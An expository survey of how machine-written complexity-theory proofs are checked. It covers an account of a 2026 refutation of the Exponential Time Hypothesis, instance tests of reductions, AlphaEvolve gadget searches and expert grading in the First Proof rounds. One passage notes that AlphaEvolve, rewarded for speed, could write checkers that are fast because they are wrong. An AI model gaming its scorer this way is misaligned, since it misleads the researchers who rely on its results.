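An early attempt by a language model shows what these tests would have caught. In *Large Language Model for Science* (2023), Qingxiu Dong and colleagues led OpenAI's GPT-4 through a 97-turn dialogue about P versus NP. Their method, which they call Socratic reasoning, has the model repeatedly break a problem into smaller questions, answer them and combine the answers. GPT-4 concluded that P ≠ NP. The paper describes the reasoning as rigorous and notes that the conclusion agrees with *SAT Requires Exhaustive Search*, a manuscript by Ke Xu and Guangyan Zhou from the same year. This agreement is weak evidence because Xu and Zhou also co-wrote the GPT-4 paper, and the people questioning GPT-4 already had that conclusion in mind.

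Xu and Zhou consider random constraint problems in which each of n variables can take d values. They tune the problems so that a small change to one constraint can turn an instance with exactly one solution into one with none. They then argue that no algorithm can do substantially better than trying all d^n assignments. In a crucial step, they assume that an algorithm fixes the value of one variable and solves the smaller problems that result, so a fast algorithm would have to skip some of them.

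An algorithm does not have to fix a variable and recurse. In 2004 Ryan Williams found a different method for constraints that each involve two variables. It splits the variables into three equal groups, lists all d^(n/3) assignments for each group, and links two assignments from different groups if they violate no constraint together. A solution is then a triangle of three linked assignments, one from each group, which fast matrix multiplication can find. This takes about d^(0.8n) steps, far fewer than d^n.

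The argument failed to cover every algorithm. It also failed to explain why the same reasoning does not apply to linear equations modulo 2, where changing the right-hand side of one equation can likewise turn a system with one solution into a system with none. Nor did it deal with relativization. If the algorithm is given an oracle that solves every problem in NP, the reasoning about smaller problems stays the same, but its conclusion becomes false. The length of the dialogue does not fill these gaps. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so the episode is little evidence of what they would write today, but any new attempt would have to meet the same requirements.

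### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation

Because unconditional lower bounds are so hard to prove, researchers often settle for conditional ones. Among the most popular assumptions was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, state it as follows:

There is a constant ε > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT on inputs with n variables in O(2^(εn)) time.

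The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is much stronger than P ≠ NP. An algorithm that solved 3-SAT in 2^√n steps would refute ETH and still be far from polynomial. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is a further assumption about k-SAT, in which clauses have up to k literals. Under SETH, for every ε > 0 there is a k such that k-SAT takes more than 2^((1−ε)n) time.

Both are false. OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26, 2026. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, restate the main theorem of its manuscript: for every fixed k, a deterministic algorithm counts the satisfying assignments of a k-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses, using polynomial memory, in time

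(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n).

Counting solutions also reveals whether there are any. The exponent is n multiplied by log log n / √log n, a factor that shrinks towards zero as n grows. For any ε > 0, the exponent is therefore below εn once n is large enough, which contradicts ETH and also SETH, since SETH implies ETH. If the number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of n, the theorem gives a slightly smaller exponent, O(n / √log n).

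Dias and Lima explain one of the manuscript's two methods with a three-variable example. The clauses are (x₁ ∨ x₂) and (x₂ ∨ x₃), and five of the eight assignments satisfy both. Each clause scores 1 if an assignment satisfies it and 0 otherwise, so multiplying the two scores and adding up the products over all assignments gives 5. The method then replaces x₂, in the second clause only, with the blend (1 − T)·x₂ + T·x₃, where T can vary. At T = 0 this is the original problem. At T = 1 the second clause mentions only x₃, so the problem splits into two independent parts with 3 solutions and 1 solution, and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. For other values of T the total is not a count of solutions, but it always lies on the straight line 5 − 2T. The value 3 and the slope −2 at T = 1 are therefore enough to recover the answer, 5, at T = 0.

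On large formulas the line becomes a polynomial of higher degree, and most of the difficulty is in computing its slopes efficiently. The manuscript's best bound comes from another method, which combines small tables of numbers along a network. An argument about algorithms that try assignments, or fix variables one at a time, would not have covered either method.

The refutation concerns asymptotic growth and doesn't make any practical formula easier to solve. The manuscript gives no value for the constant hidden in its big-O bound. Dias and Lima calculate that if the constant were 2, the general bound would improve on brute force only above about 10^32 variables, and if it were 3, only above about 10^126.

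OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the manuscript as "a form of raw research data" and said the company had asked outside experts to organise groups to understand it. Much of the evidence that the result is correct comes from outside the manuscript. OpenAI released a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute ETH, and Szeider checked that its formal statement expresses the intended result. An internal Claude model had independently found another algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). That result also has a Lean proof. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary, self-contained 18-page refutation. They developed it with extensive help from ChatGPT, according to John D. Cook's *An elementary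 refutation of ETH* (2026).

### What is left of a proof that assumed ETH

A theorem based on ETH has the form "if ETH holds, then problem B has no algorithm faster than a given time bound". If the reduction from 3-SAT to B was correct in September 2026, it is still correct now that ETH has been refuted, and the implication is still true. But the theorem no longer gives any reason to believe that B is hard. A grader therefore has to check both whether the bound follows from the assumption and whether the assumption is still credible.

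The first of these creates a logical trap, because an implication with a false premise is true whatever its conclusion. A model asked to prove an ETH-based theorem could now simply cite the refutation of ETH, and its answer would be formally valid for every problem B, including trivial ones. To test whether the model can construct a reduction, an evaluator has to ask for the reduction and forbid the use of ETH's falsity.

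For some problems, the conclusion is now false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists Vertex Cover and Independent Set among the problems that have subexponential algorithms because 3-SAT does. Clique has one too, since a clique in a graph is an independent set in the graph with edges and non-edges exchanged. So the old claim that Clique takes 2^(cn) time for some constant c > 0 on graphs with n vertices is false, even though it was correctly derived from ETH.

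For other problems the conclusion may well be true. Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new algorithm doesn't help with Subset Sum or the Traveling Salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. *Monotone Local Search* describes the same obstacle for problems whose solution has to be a connected set of vertices. A natural encoding of connectivity uses about n log n variables, so OpenAI's bound gives an exponent of roughly n · √log n · log log n, which is larger than n.

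Many of the old results also survive with a slightly weaker bound. Brunner and colleagues propose replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt stated in 1990. They prove it equivalent to the claim that, for every ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in O(2^(n^(1−ε))) time. OpenAI's algorithm is consistent with the hypothesis because its exponent grows faster than n^c for every fixed c < 1.

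The same reductions give new bounds under the Satisfiability Hypothesis. If a polynomial-time reduction turns a 3-SAT formula of size s (variables plus clauses) into an instance of a problem B with size about s^b, the hypothesis rules out algorithms for B that take 2^O(L^(1/b − ε)) time on instances of size L. For Independent Set, where b = 1, it still rules out a running time of 2^(n^0.99). For Planar 3-SAT, which is 3-SAT restricted to formulas that can be drawn without crossing lines, the known reduction squares the size. The Satisfiability Hypothesis therefore rules out 2^(n^0.49), while ETH rules out every running time whose exponent grows more slowly than √n.

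The replacement assumption gives less precise lower bounds because it cannot distinguish exponents that differ only by logarithmic factors. It is also unproved, so a repaired theorem is still only as credible as its assumption. Ordinary NP-hardness proofs need no repair because they assume only that P differs from NP.

Graders also have to check the exact version of an assumption. The refutations cover k-SAT for each fixed k. Brunner and colleagues note that a hypothesis very close to SETH remains open, namely that no algorithm solves satisfiability in 2^((1−ε)n) · m^O(1) time when clause length is unlimited. If a proof assumes "SETH" without defining it, a grader has to work out which of the two hypotheses the reduction uses.

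ETH was not the only casualty. The 3SUM problem asks whether three of n given integers add up to zero, and many conditional lower bounds assumed that no algorithm solves it in O(n^(2−ε)) time for any ε > 0. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch reports that Anthropic found an algorithm that takes O(n^1.9992) time. Leaving constants aside, that saves less than 2% on a billion numbers, but it is enough to refute the assumption. The corresponding assumption about shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network, that no algorithm substantially beats n³, fell to an O(n^2.9995) algorithm for integer weights. (The Unique Games Conjecture, another common assumption, turned out to be true.)

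Two years earlier, Gasarch had explained why he believed the three failed assumptions, mainly because many people had looked for faster algorithms without finding any. He already regretted that the assumptions had no equivalent of Cook's theorem, which covers all of NP, whereas only about 15 to 20 problems were known to be tied to 3SUM in this way. He now suggests assuming that 3SUM takes about n^1.5 time, "at least until AI gives" a faster algorithm.

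A paper can also refute an assumption without mentioning it. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) observes that, through a known reduction between circuits, the refutations of ETH also refute the Sparse Max-3-SAT Hypothesis, an assumption about satisfying as many clauses as possible. Neither refutation paper mentions this, so a grader who searched them for the hypothesis by name would have found nothing against it. To find the problem, the grader would have had to work out what else the hypothesis implies.

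## Testing a reduction by running it

The construction in a reduction is an algorithm, so anyone who doubts it can write it as code, run it on small inputs and look for a wrong answer. An instance test has four steps:

1. Write the construction as a program that turns an instance of A into an instance of B.
2. Choose small instances of A, either all of them up to some size or a random sample.
3. Decide each instance of A, and the instance of B built from it, by exhaustive search or with a solver.
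4. Compare the two answers. A single disagreement proves the construction wrong.

You can test a reduction without reading its proof. The biclique construction that o1 gave DiCicco and colleagues, for example, fails when the input is a single edge with k = 2.

A test can miss a wrong reduction if it uses only yes-instances, and small instances may all be yes-instances. For example, in 3-SAT with three different variables in each clause, a clause is false under exactly one eighth of all assignments, so every formula with at most seven clauses is satisfiable. If a tester tries only these formulas, a program that ignores its input and always outputs the same yes-instance of B will pass.

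A tester can find more errors with small inputs by also running the proof's translations between solutions. Suppose someone forgets the triangle edges in the reduction from 3-SAT to Independent Set. Leaving out edges can only create independent sets, so satisfiable formulas still give yes-instances. The yes/no answers can differ only on unsatisfiable formulas, which need at least eight clauses. But the translation test can find the error in the two-clause example from Zhang and colleagues. A solver may now return x₁ and x₃ from the same clause, and these translate back to an assignment that makes the second clause false.

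### Three tools

*Automatic Evaluation of Reductions between NP-Complete Problems* (Creus, Fernández and Godoy, 2014) describes an online judge for student exercises. Students write a reduction from problem A to problem B in RedNP, a small language similar to C. The teacher supplies test instances of A and two trusted reductions, from A to SAT and from B to SAT. For each instance, the judge makes one formula directly from the instance and another from the output of the student's program. A SAT solver then checks whether the formulas are both satisfiable or both unsatisfiable.

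RACSO's *Format for describing reductions between decisional problems* gives an example program, only a few lines long, that reduces Vertex Cover to Dominating Set. Dominating Set asks for k vertices such that every other vertex is adjacent to one of them. The program keeps k and all the edges of the graph, and for each edge it adds a new vertex joined to both ends. It has to leave out vertices that have no edges. A graph with one vertex and no edges has a vertex cover of size 0, but if the program kept that vertex, a dominating set would have to include it. A teacher who tests only connected graphs with at least one edge would not notice a program that makes this mistake.

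RedNP compares only yes-or-no answers. Creus and colleagues also point out that the solver requires small instances, because chaining two reductions produces large formulas, whereas testing running time requires large instances.

The Karp language automates more of the work. A user defines a problem by describing its instances, certificates and verifier, and Karp derives an instance generator and a solver from the definition. The user then writes the construction and both translations between certificates. In each round of testing (ten by default), Karp generates an instance of A, builds the instance of B, solves both and compares the answers. If both answers are yes, it translates each solution into a certificate for the other problem and runs that problem's verifier on it.

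Zhang and colleagues programmed 25 reductions from a standard algorithms textbook, 20 of them end-of-chapter exercises. Ten rounds took between 0.7 and 56 seconds on average, depending on the reduction. They also tried ten wrong reductions. Five were student mistakes that instructors had reported, and five were errors the researchers had made or come across, including the faulty textbook reduction to Directed Hamiltonian Cycle. Karp caught most of them within ten rounds and all of them within twenty.

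Catching all ten known errors is a good result, but they may be easier to find than unnoticed ones. The sample is also small. A method that misses a quarter of wrong reductions would still catch ten out of ten about 6% of the time. For four source problems, including Subset Sum and Graph Colouring, the researchers had to replace the default generator because it did not produce a good mix of yes- and no-instances.

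Karp tests the backward translation on only one solution per instance, whichever the solver returns. Pan and colleagues' unit tests had the same weakness. Whether such a test finds an error can depend on the solver, as o1's reduction to Induced Matching shows. When the input is a single edge and k = 1, any of six edges is a valid matching, but o1's translation returns the empty set for the four crossing edges. A solver that picks an edge at random exposes the faulty argument two times out of three, while one that always returns the first edge in its list may never expose it.

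Janičić's method checks all instances of a given size instead of sampling them. It uses URSA, a system that translates programs into SAT formulas. The user fixes only the size of the instance and leaves its contents unknown, so for a graph problem every possible edge becomes a true-or-false variable. URSA then uses a SAT solver to search for a counterexample. For the reduction from Clique to Vertex Cover, a counterexample is a graph and a set of vertices such that either the set is a large enough clique or its complement is a small enough vertex cover, but not both. With 50 vertices and k = 20, the formula has 6,430 variables and 21,811 clauses, and a solver showed in about two seconds that no counterexample exists. This run covers all 2^1225 graphs on 50 labelled vertices.

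The method is weaker when the constructed instance has parts that the original solution does not determine. In the standard reduction from 3-SAT to 3-colouring, for example, the extra vertices in each clause gadget need colours too. A counterexample to the forward direction would be a satisfiable formula whose graph has no valid colouring. A SAT solver cannot search for this directly, because it looks for one set of values that works, and having no valid colouring is a condition on all colourings. Janičić therefore checks only the backward direction, where a counterexample is a valid colouring that translates to an assignment that does not satisfy the formula. For formulas with 10 variables and 15 clauses, the solver ruled out any such counterexample in about 42 seconds. He notes that such a result holds only for the size tested.

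### A wrong reduction that passes

The biclique construction shows that a wrong reduction can pass many tests on small graphs. Suppose we repair its forward direction by joining each vertex to its own copy. The repaired construction then gives the right answer for every k on all 52 graphs with up to five vertices, counting graphs that differ only in the names of their vertices as one. Of the 156 graphs with six vertices, it fails only on K₃,₃, with k = 3.

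Suppose the constructed graph has a biclique with k vertices per side, but the original graph G has no clique of size k. Let L be the set of vertices on the biclique's left side, R the set of vertices whose copies are on its right side, and i the number of vertices in both L and R.

- Every vertex in both sets is adjacent in G to all the other vertices in L and R. If i = k, these shared vertices form a clique of size k, which we assumed does not exist.
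- If i is smaller than k, we can add one vertex that is only in L and one that is only in R. These two are adjacent to each other and to all the shared vertices, so G has a clique of size i + 2.
- Therefore i + 2 is less than k, so i is at most k − 3. Since i cannot be negative, k is at least 3.
- L and R together contain 2k − i vertices, which is at least k + 3. G therefore has at least six vertices.

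If G has exactly six vertices, then k = 3 and i = 0. L and R are separate groups of three vertices with all nine edges between them, and any further edge would create a triangle, so G can only be K₃,₃. On seven vertices, the same reasoning gives five failures among 1,044 graphs.

Exhaustive testing up to six vertices finds the error, but random testing probably won't. If we draw a graph on six labelled vertices by flipping a coin for each possible edge, the chance of getting K₃,₃ is 10 in 32,768, or about 1 in 3,300. Ten such graphs, all tested with k = 3, would expose the error about 0.3% of the time. A 95% chance takes nearly 10,000 graphs. (Karp's generators are tuned to produce varied graphs, so its odds would be different.)

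Testing o1's backward translation works better. It takes the left half of the biclique as the clique, which fails on a ring of four vertices with k = 2. Two opposite vertices on the left and copies of the other two on the right form a biclique, but opposite vertices are not adjacent. The yes-or-no answers still agree, because the ring has an edge and therefore a clique of size 2. The failure shows that the argument is wrong, but not that the construction is, so a tester should look harder for a graph on which the answers differ.

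Janičić's method can also miss the error if the user describes the solutions too narrowly. If the user tells URSA that both halves of the biclique must match the proposed clique, the solver will find no counterexample at any size. If the user requires only the left half to match, the solver can find the four-vertex ring.

For this construction, we can prove that six vertices are enough to find a failure. We usually don't know such a bound, and another wrong construction might first fail at a size that no solver can handle. Testing can refute a construction but cannot prove that it works on instances larger than those tested.

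### Gadgets that a finite check can prove correct

Finite checking can prove a reduction correct if a separate argument shows that everything depends on a fixed gadget. In a standard example, each 3-SAT clause with literals x₁, x₂ and x₃ becomes ten shorter clauses, with one new variable z:

x₁, x₂, x₃, z, ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂, ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃, ¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₁, x₁ ∨ ¬z, x₂ ∨ ¬z, x₃ ∨ ¬z

The target problem, MAX-2-SAT, asks how many of the short clauses can be true at once. There are only 16 cases to check, and because the gadget treats the three literals alike, they fit in a small table:

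| True literals among x₁, x₂, x₃ | Short clauses true if z is false | Short clauses true if z is true | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

If the original clause is true, seven short clauses can be true; otherwise, only six can. Each gadget has its own z, so in a formula with m clauses we can choose the best z for each gadget separately and add up the counts. With these choices, an assignment that satisfies s of the m clauses makes 6m + s short clauses true. The formula is therefore satisfiable exactly when 7m short clauses can be true at once. The table and this argument prove the reduction correct for formulas of every size.

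*Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, 2025) uses this gadget as an illustration, but prints the last three clauses with ¬x₁, ¬x₂ and ¬x₃ instead of x₁, x₂ and x₃. With those signs the gadget fails, because when all three literals are false, setting z to true makes seven short clauses true. None of the paper's results depends on the illustration, but the error shows how easily a reader can miss a wrong sign that 16 evaluations would catch.

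Their own, much larger gadgets come from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system. In it, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program that searches for gadgets, and another program scores the results. The aim was to prove hardness of approximation, meaning that even finding a solution close to the best one is NP-hard.

One target was MAX-k-CUT, the problem of dividing a graph's vertices into k groups so that as many edges as possible are cut, meaning that they run between different groups. The reduction starts from systems of equations such as x + y + z = 1, where only remainders after division by k matter. Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish systems in which almost all equations can hold at once from systems in which only about 1/k of them can. For k = 3, the new gadgets turn these two cases into graphs where about 57/62 of the edges can be cut and graphs where at most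 about 55/62 can. An algorithm guaranteed to cut more than 55/57 (about 0.9649) of the maximum possible number of edges could tell the two cases apart, so achieving that guarantee is NP-hard.

A smaller factor is a stronger result. The factor of 0.9649 improves on earlier results from gadgets, but a different technique had already given 16/17, or about 0.941. For k = 4, Nagda and colleagues report improving the overall record from 0.9883 to 0.987. The rounded cut fractions in their theorem, 0.9349 and 0.9238, give a ratio of about 0.988, so one of the printed numbers seems to be wrong. A ratio of 0.988 would still be a slight improvement on the record.

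Scoring a gadget with m variables by brute force means trying k^m assignments. The largest gadgets have 14 variables for k = 3 and 19 for k = 4, or about 4.8 million and 275 billion assignments. Brute force was too slow for a search that had to score many candidates, so the researchers also had AlphaEvolve rewrite the scoring program. The new versions ran about 10,000 times faster on gadgets of these sizes.

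A system rewarded for speed may produce a checker that is fast because it is wrong. The researchers tested each version on graphs from 20 random models and had a separate language model judge whether the code was correct. Either safeguard alone let wrong checkers through, but human inspection suggested that using both was enough. Brute force could not find the right answers for larger graphs, so the researchers got them from earlier versions that had passed the same tests.

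The theorems don't depend on the fast checkers, which the researchers used only during the search. They checked the final gadgets with a brute-force program that tries every assignment. A faulty fast checker could have wasted computing time or missed a good gadget, but it could not have made a false theorem look proved. Readers still have to trust the brute-force program and the written proof that connects the gadgets to the theorems.

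That proof took the most human work for the Traveling Salesman problem, where distances obey the triangle inequality and the goal is a shortest round trip. Earlier proofs treated the gadget and the rest of the reduction as a single argument, so there was no separate condition for a program to check. Nagda and colleagues reorganised the proof to isolate one. The condition has to cover "dishonest" collections of tours, which interact with the rest of the graph in unwanted ways. AlphaEvolve then found a gadget that adds 10 to the tour's length when its equation holds and at least 11 when it does not, compared with 13 and 14 before. It is therefore NP-hard to guarantee a tour less than 111/110 times the shortest length, up from the previous bound of 117/116.

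Another set of results involved checking a single graph. These results concern the upper bounds that an efficient algorithm can certify on the largest cut in random graphs where every vertex has three or four edges. Under an earlier conjecture, one highly regular graph with a large cut is enough to show a limit on these bounds. AlphaEvolve searched for the graph and the cut together, so the scoring program only had to count edges and compute the graph's eigenvalues. The largest graph it found has 163 vertices. The resulting lower bound is conditional on the conjecture, and checking the graph does not make the conjecture more credible.

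In the paper's acknowledgments, the researchers thank Uriel Feige for finding an error in an earlier version of one appendix. The error was in the proof of the upper bounds for random graphs, which they had derived by analysis, and not in the gadgets.

### When a program can decide correctness

Someone has to prove the link between gadget and theorem for each new kind of reduction. No program can decide, for every pair of problems A and B and every construction, whether the construction correctly reduces A to B. Grange, Vehlken and colleagues (2024), in *Specification and Automatic Verification of Computational Reductions*, prove this even for very simple constructions. If every instance of A is a no-instance, the construction is correct exactly when it never outputs a yes-instance of B, and checking this may involve infinitely many outputs. The question is already undecidable when B is just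 the problem of deciding whether every vertex of a graph has an outgoing edge and the construction is defined by logical formulas without quantifiers.

Correctness is decidable for more restricted constructions. An edge gadget reduction keeps all the vertices of a graph and replaces each edge with a copy of one fixed graph. One example reduces Vertex Cover to Feedback Vertex Set, which asks for k vertices whose removal destroys all cycles. The usual gadget is a triangle on the edge's two endpoints and a new vertex. Grange and colleagues prove that a gadget works for this pair of problems exactly when it contains a cycle and removing either endpoint alone destroys all its cycles. A program can check this condition in an instant, and the result holds for graphs of every size. If the gadget fails, the program can produce a counterexample. For instance, a gadget with a separate triangle at each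 endpoint fails on a single edge, where one vertex is enough for a vertex cover but breaking both triangles requires removing two.

They also prove a general theorem for edge gadgets. For any fixed source problem, a gadget's correctness is decidable if monadic second-order logic can express the target problem. This logic allows statements about sets of vertices and can express some NP-complete problems, such as 3-colouring. The proof sorts all possible gadgets into finitely many classes such that either every gadget in a class works or none does, so a lookup table with one entry per class would settle every case. But the proof shows only that a correct table exists, and doesn't provide a general way to fill it in.

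Another of their theorems allows a wider range of constructions but requires the target problem to be expressible in first-order logic. Every such problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, so this theorem can't help check NP-hardness proofs. A prototype of their system has been used in courses with more than 300 students at two German universities, where the exercises use a limited set of problems and building blocks.

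Searching for reductions has the same limits. In *Experiments with Reduction Finding*, Jordan and Kaiser note that it is undecidable in general whether a reduction exists between two given problems. Their programs search for reductions that work on all inputs up to a fixed size, so any reduction they find still needs a proof for larger inputs.

### Running time and the step from prose to code

Instance tests on small inputs give almost no information about running time. A construction that makes one vertex for every subset of its input produces only 1,024 vertices from ten elements, so the test finishes too quickly for anyone to notice a problem. Even a construction that solves its input by brute force can pass every instance test.

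A tester can check separately whether a reduction runs in polynomial time, because this doesn't require solving any instances. The tester runs the reduction on increasingly large inputs and records the time and the size of the output. If the input grows from 10 to 20 elements, an output of size n³ grows by a factor of 8 and one of size 2^n by a factor of 1,024. Slow growth on the chosen inputs is evidence that the reduction is polynomial but doesn't prove it, since the growth may not stay slow on larger inputs.

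The Karp language can express only polynomial-time constructions. It does not let a program loop up to a number written in binary, which rules out mistakes like building a path with as many vertices as the value of an input number. URSA requires every loop to have a known bound, so a reader can usually work out the running time from the code.

All these tools test code, but a language model's proof usually describes the construction in prose, and whoever translates it into code may fix an error without noticing. For example, the construction in o1's biclique answer fails on a single edge. If a programmer reads "every pair" of clique vertices as including a vertex paired with itself, the code will join each vertex to its own copy and pass on all 52 graphs with up to five vertices. The programmer also has to decide whether the required size counts vertices per side or in total, since o1's answer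 uses both. A programmer can also make a correct reduction fail by forgetting an edge, and the tester may then blame the proof.

No one seems to have measured how often language models make such mistakes when they translate reductions into code. The closest evidence concerns formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by rules. According to *NILE* (2026), current models translate prose descriptions well into regular expressions, but less well into context-free representations, which can describe nested structures. The regular expressions also tend to be structured quite differently from the descriptions, which makes it harder to trace an error back to the prose.

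Writing a reduction in Karp takes effort even for experts. Zhang and colleagues asked five doctoral students in theoretical computer science to define a problem in Karp and program a reduction to it. Four finished within four hours. Three of them found errors in their solutions through Karp's counterexamples, which helped them reach a correct reduction.

A simple way to catch errors in translating a proof into code is to work out a very small case by hand from the prose and compare it with the program's output. For a graph with n vertices and m edges, o1's text describes a bipartite graph with 2m edges, while the repaired version has 2m + n. If the input graph is two vertices joined by an edge, the first construction has two edges and the second has four.

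## Grading by human experts

Running a reduction tests its construction, but someone still has to judge the argument that the construction always works. A lower bound gives graders nothing to run, so they can only check the argument. The grader is usually an expert who knows the field well enough to tell a harmless omission from a missing idea.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) summarises referees' reports on 39 machine-written solutions from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research mathematics. None of the ten problems asks for a hardness proof (the closest is in computability theory), but the same methods of checking apply. One referee refuted two inequalities by rescaling. Multiplying every length by c multiplies their left sides by c⁴ and their right sides by c⁵, so they cannot hold at every scale. Others constructed a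 counterexample to a lemma. Referees also looked up citations and found that one solution had quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it was supposed to prove, from a paper that contains no such theorem. Another solution cited a result as if it held everywhere, when it holds only outside a negligible set of exceptions. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have trouble isolating that error.

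Expert verdicts are also the standard for testing automatic graders, because there is no other general way to settle whether a prose proof is correct. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), for example, builds its test from the First Proof referees' verdicts. If an expert verdict is wrong, such a test counts a grader's correct answer as an error.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) shows how much labelling errors can distort a grader's measured error rate. Of 200 solutions to mathematics problems, 42 originally counted as valid because all their steps were labelled "correct". The researchers re-examined the set and moved five of the 42 to invalid. A perfect grader scored against the original labels would therefore have appeared to reject 12% of correct proofs. One of the five solutions left out the upper-bound half of its proof, which takes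 a full page in the official solution. Labelling one step at a time can easily miss such an omission because there is no step to mark wrong.

### Two ways to mark a reduction

DiCicco and colleagues had a single graduate student in theoretical computer science grade the reductions. The student gave a 0 to completely incorrect answers, a 1 to constructions with significant but fixable flaws, and a 2 to reductions that were correct or had only minor errors. Eight of the reductions were at undergraduate homework level and eight were harder. OpenAI's o1 did best, averaging 1.5 on the homework set and 0.875 on the harder set, though these scores are now dated.

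With so few answers, a single mark can decide a result. Training a Llama model on the Karp Dataset raised its average on the harder set from 0.375 to 0.5, or from 3 total points to 4. The whole increase came from one answer, a reduction from 3-colouring to a clustering problem, whose mark rose from 1 to 2. A second grader might well have given both versions the same mark. The paper is also inconsistent about which reductions were in the homework set, since only four of the eight listed in its appendix match those in the table of scores.

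The University of Illinois' *CS/ECE 374 Standard Rubrics* (2025), written for a theory course, instead divide ten points among separate requirements. The table applies the NP-hardness rubric to the two o1 answers that DiCicco and colleagues printed in full.

| What the grader checks | Points | Induced Matching | Balanced Biclique |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reasonable NP-hard problem to reduce from | 1 | 1 | 1 |
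| Sound structure: right direction, arbitrary instance as input, polynomial time | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A correct reduction | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Proof of the forward direction | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Proof of the backward direction | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The words "polynomial time" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 3 |

An answer without a sound structure gets no credit for anything below that row. A reduction in the wrong direction, or one whose construction takes exponential time, therefore earns at most 1 point, for choosing a reasonable problem. An incorrect reduction with a sound structure can earn up to 5 points if half of its correctness proof holds.

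The Induced Matching answer gets 7 out of 10 under this rubric, whereas the graduate student gave it 1 out of 2. It loses 2 points because its backward argument never shows that the independent set is large enough, and 1 point for not mentioning running time. It doesn't fit the three-level scale well, because a score of 1 is for a flawed construction and this construction works. The student called o1's version "not correct" without distinguishing the construction from the argument. An Illinois grader who took that to mean the construction was wrong would deduct another 2 points, leaving 5.

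The student gave the biclique answer no points, but it gets 3 under this rubric, even though its construction is wrong in both directions. A grader who missed the flaw in the forward direction would give it 5. The 3 points are for choosing a problem to reduce from and setting up the reduction properly. Students have to do both themselves, but o1 was given the source problem in the task and a template in the prompt. Without the two rubric rows for these steps, the biclique answer scores 0 out of 7 and the other answer scores 4 out of 7, which is close to the student's marks. Anyone who uses a classroom rubric for a benchmark should therefore check which points the prompt gives away.

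If a benchmark reports only passes and failures, the result depends on the passing mark. The graders for *QEDBENCH* used six levels from 0 to 1, and a proof needed at least 0.9 to pass. A proof with a small oversight, such as an unexplained fact, can still get 0.9, but a small logical error lowers the mark to 0.75. A grader who thinks o1 merely forgot to explain the size of its independent set could pass the matching proof, while one who notices that the set can be empty, which makes the stated claim false, would fail it.

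The First Proof referees used a different standard in June 2026. They could pass a proof with an error if they were confident that a mathematician in the field would fix it correctly without further review. The gap in the matching proof takes a few lines to repair, so the proof would probably have passed.

### The three rounds of First Proof

For the first round, in February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten research questions in *First Proof* (2026) and kept their own solutions encrypted until they posted them on February 13. They did not grade anyone's attempts. Participants discussed the attempts in an online forum, and the only verdict was an informal consensus.

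According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company posted ten proof attempts on February 14 and initially believed its proof for the second problem was likely correct. By February 20, after reading the organisers' commentary and further community analysis, it had concluded that the proof was wrong. It still thought five other proofs had a high chance of being correct.

The second round worked more like journal peer review. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves, replaced the systems' names with random animal names, and recruited 30 referees, three for each problem. Two or three referees read each solution. The referees met at Harvard on June 4 and 5, grading ended on June 8, and the organisers published the verdicts and reports on June 10. The grades were essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject, and the top two counted as passes. At least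 one system passed on seven of the ten problems.

The editors told referees to grade a correct and comprehensible proof no lower than "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. Some proofs therefore received this grade for a mathematical error and others only for missing references, and a reader can't tell which from the grade alone.

In First Proof's third round, referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Thirty of them met on October 8 and 9, and the *Third Batch* (2026) page lists October 14 as the results date. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct. The best system, ProofCouncil, came from an academic team and solved nine problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined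 to answer five problems and solved three of the others.

Declining was reasonable, because a wrong proof could score below zero, while a blank answer or an admitted partial result scored zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) observes that this scoring makes the burden of reading a wrong proof part of the evaluation. The survey also warns against combining the second and third rounds into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed between them.

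No one seems to have reported a reversal of any verdict from these two rounds, perhaps because the verdicts are right, or perhaps because few people have rechecked them.

### How often experts agree

The second round provides some evidence of how often referees agree. According to the editors' summaries, all the referees who made a recommendation chose the same grade for at least 21 of the 39 solutions. The editors clearly describe a split over the grade for only two solutions. For one of these, the referees disagreed about whether a correct solution was essentially flawless or needed minor revisions, but both grades are passes.

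The other dispute was about a solution to a problem on matroids, combinatorial structures that generalise independence. The solution relied on a supposedly known fact, but one of its two citations for the fact proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. They agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether the gap called for major revisions or rejection. The editors chose rejection, though the solution would have failed under either verdict.

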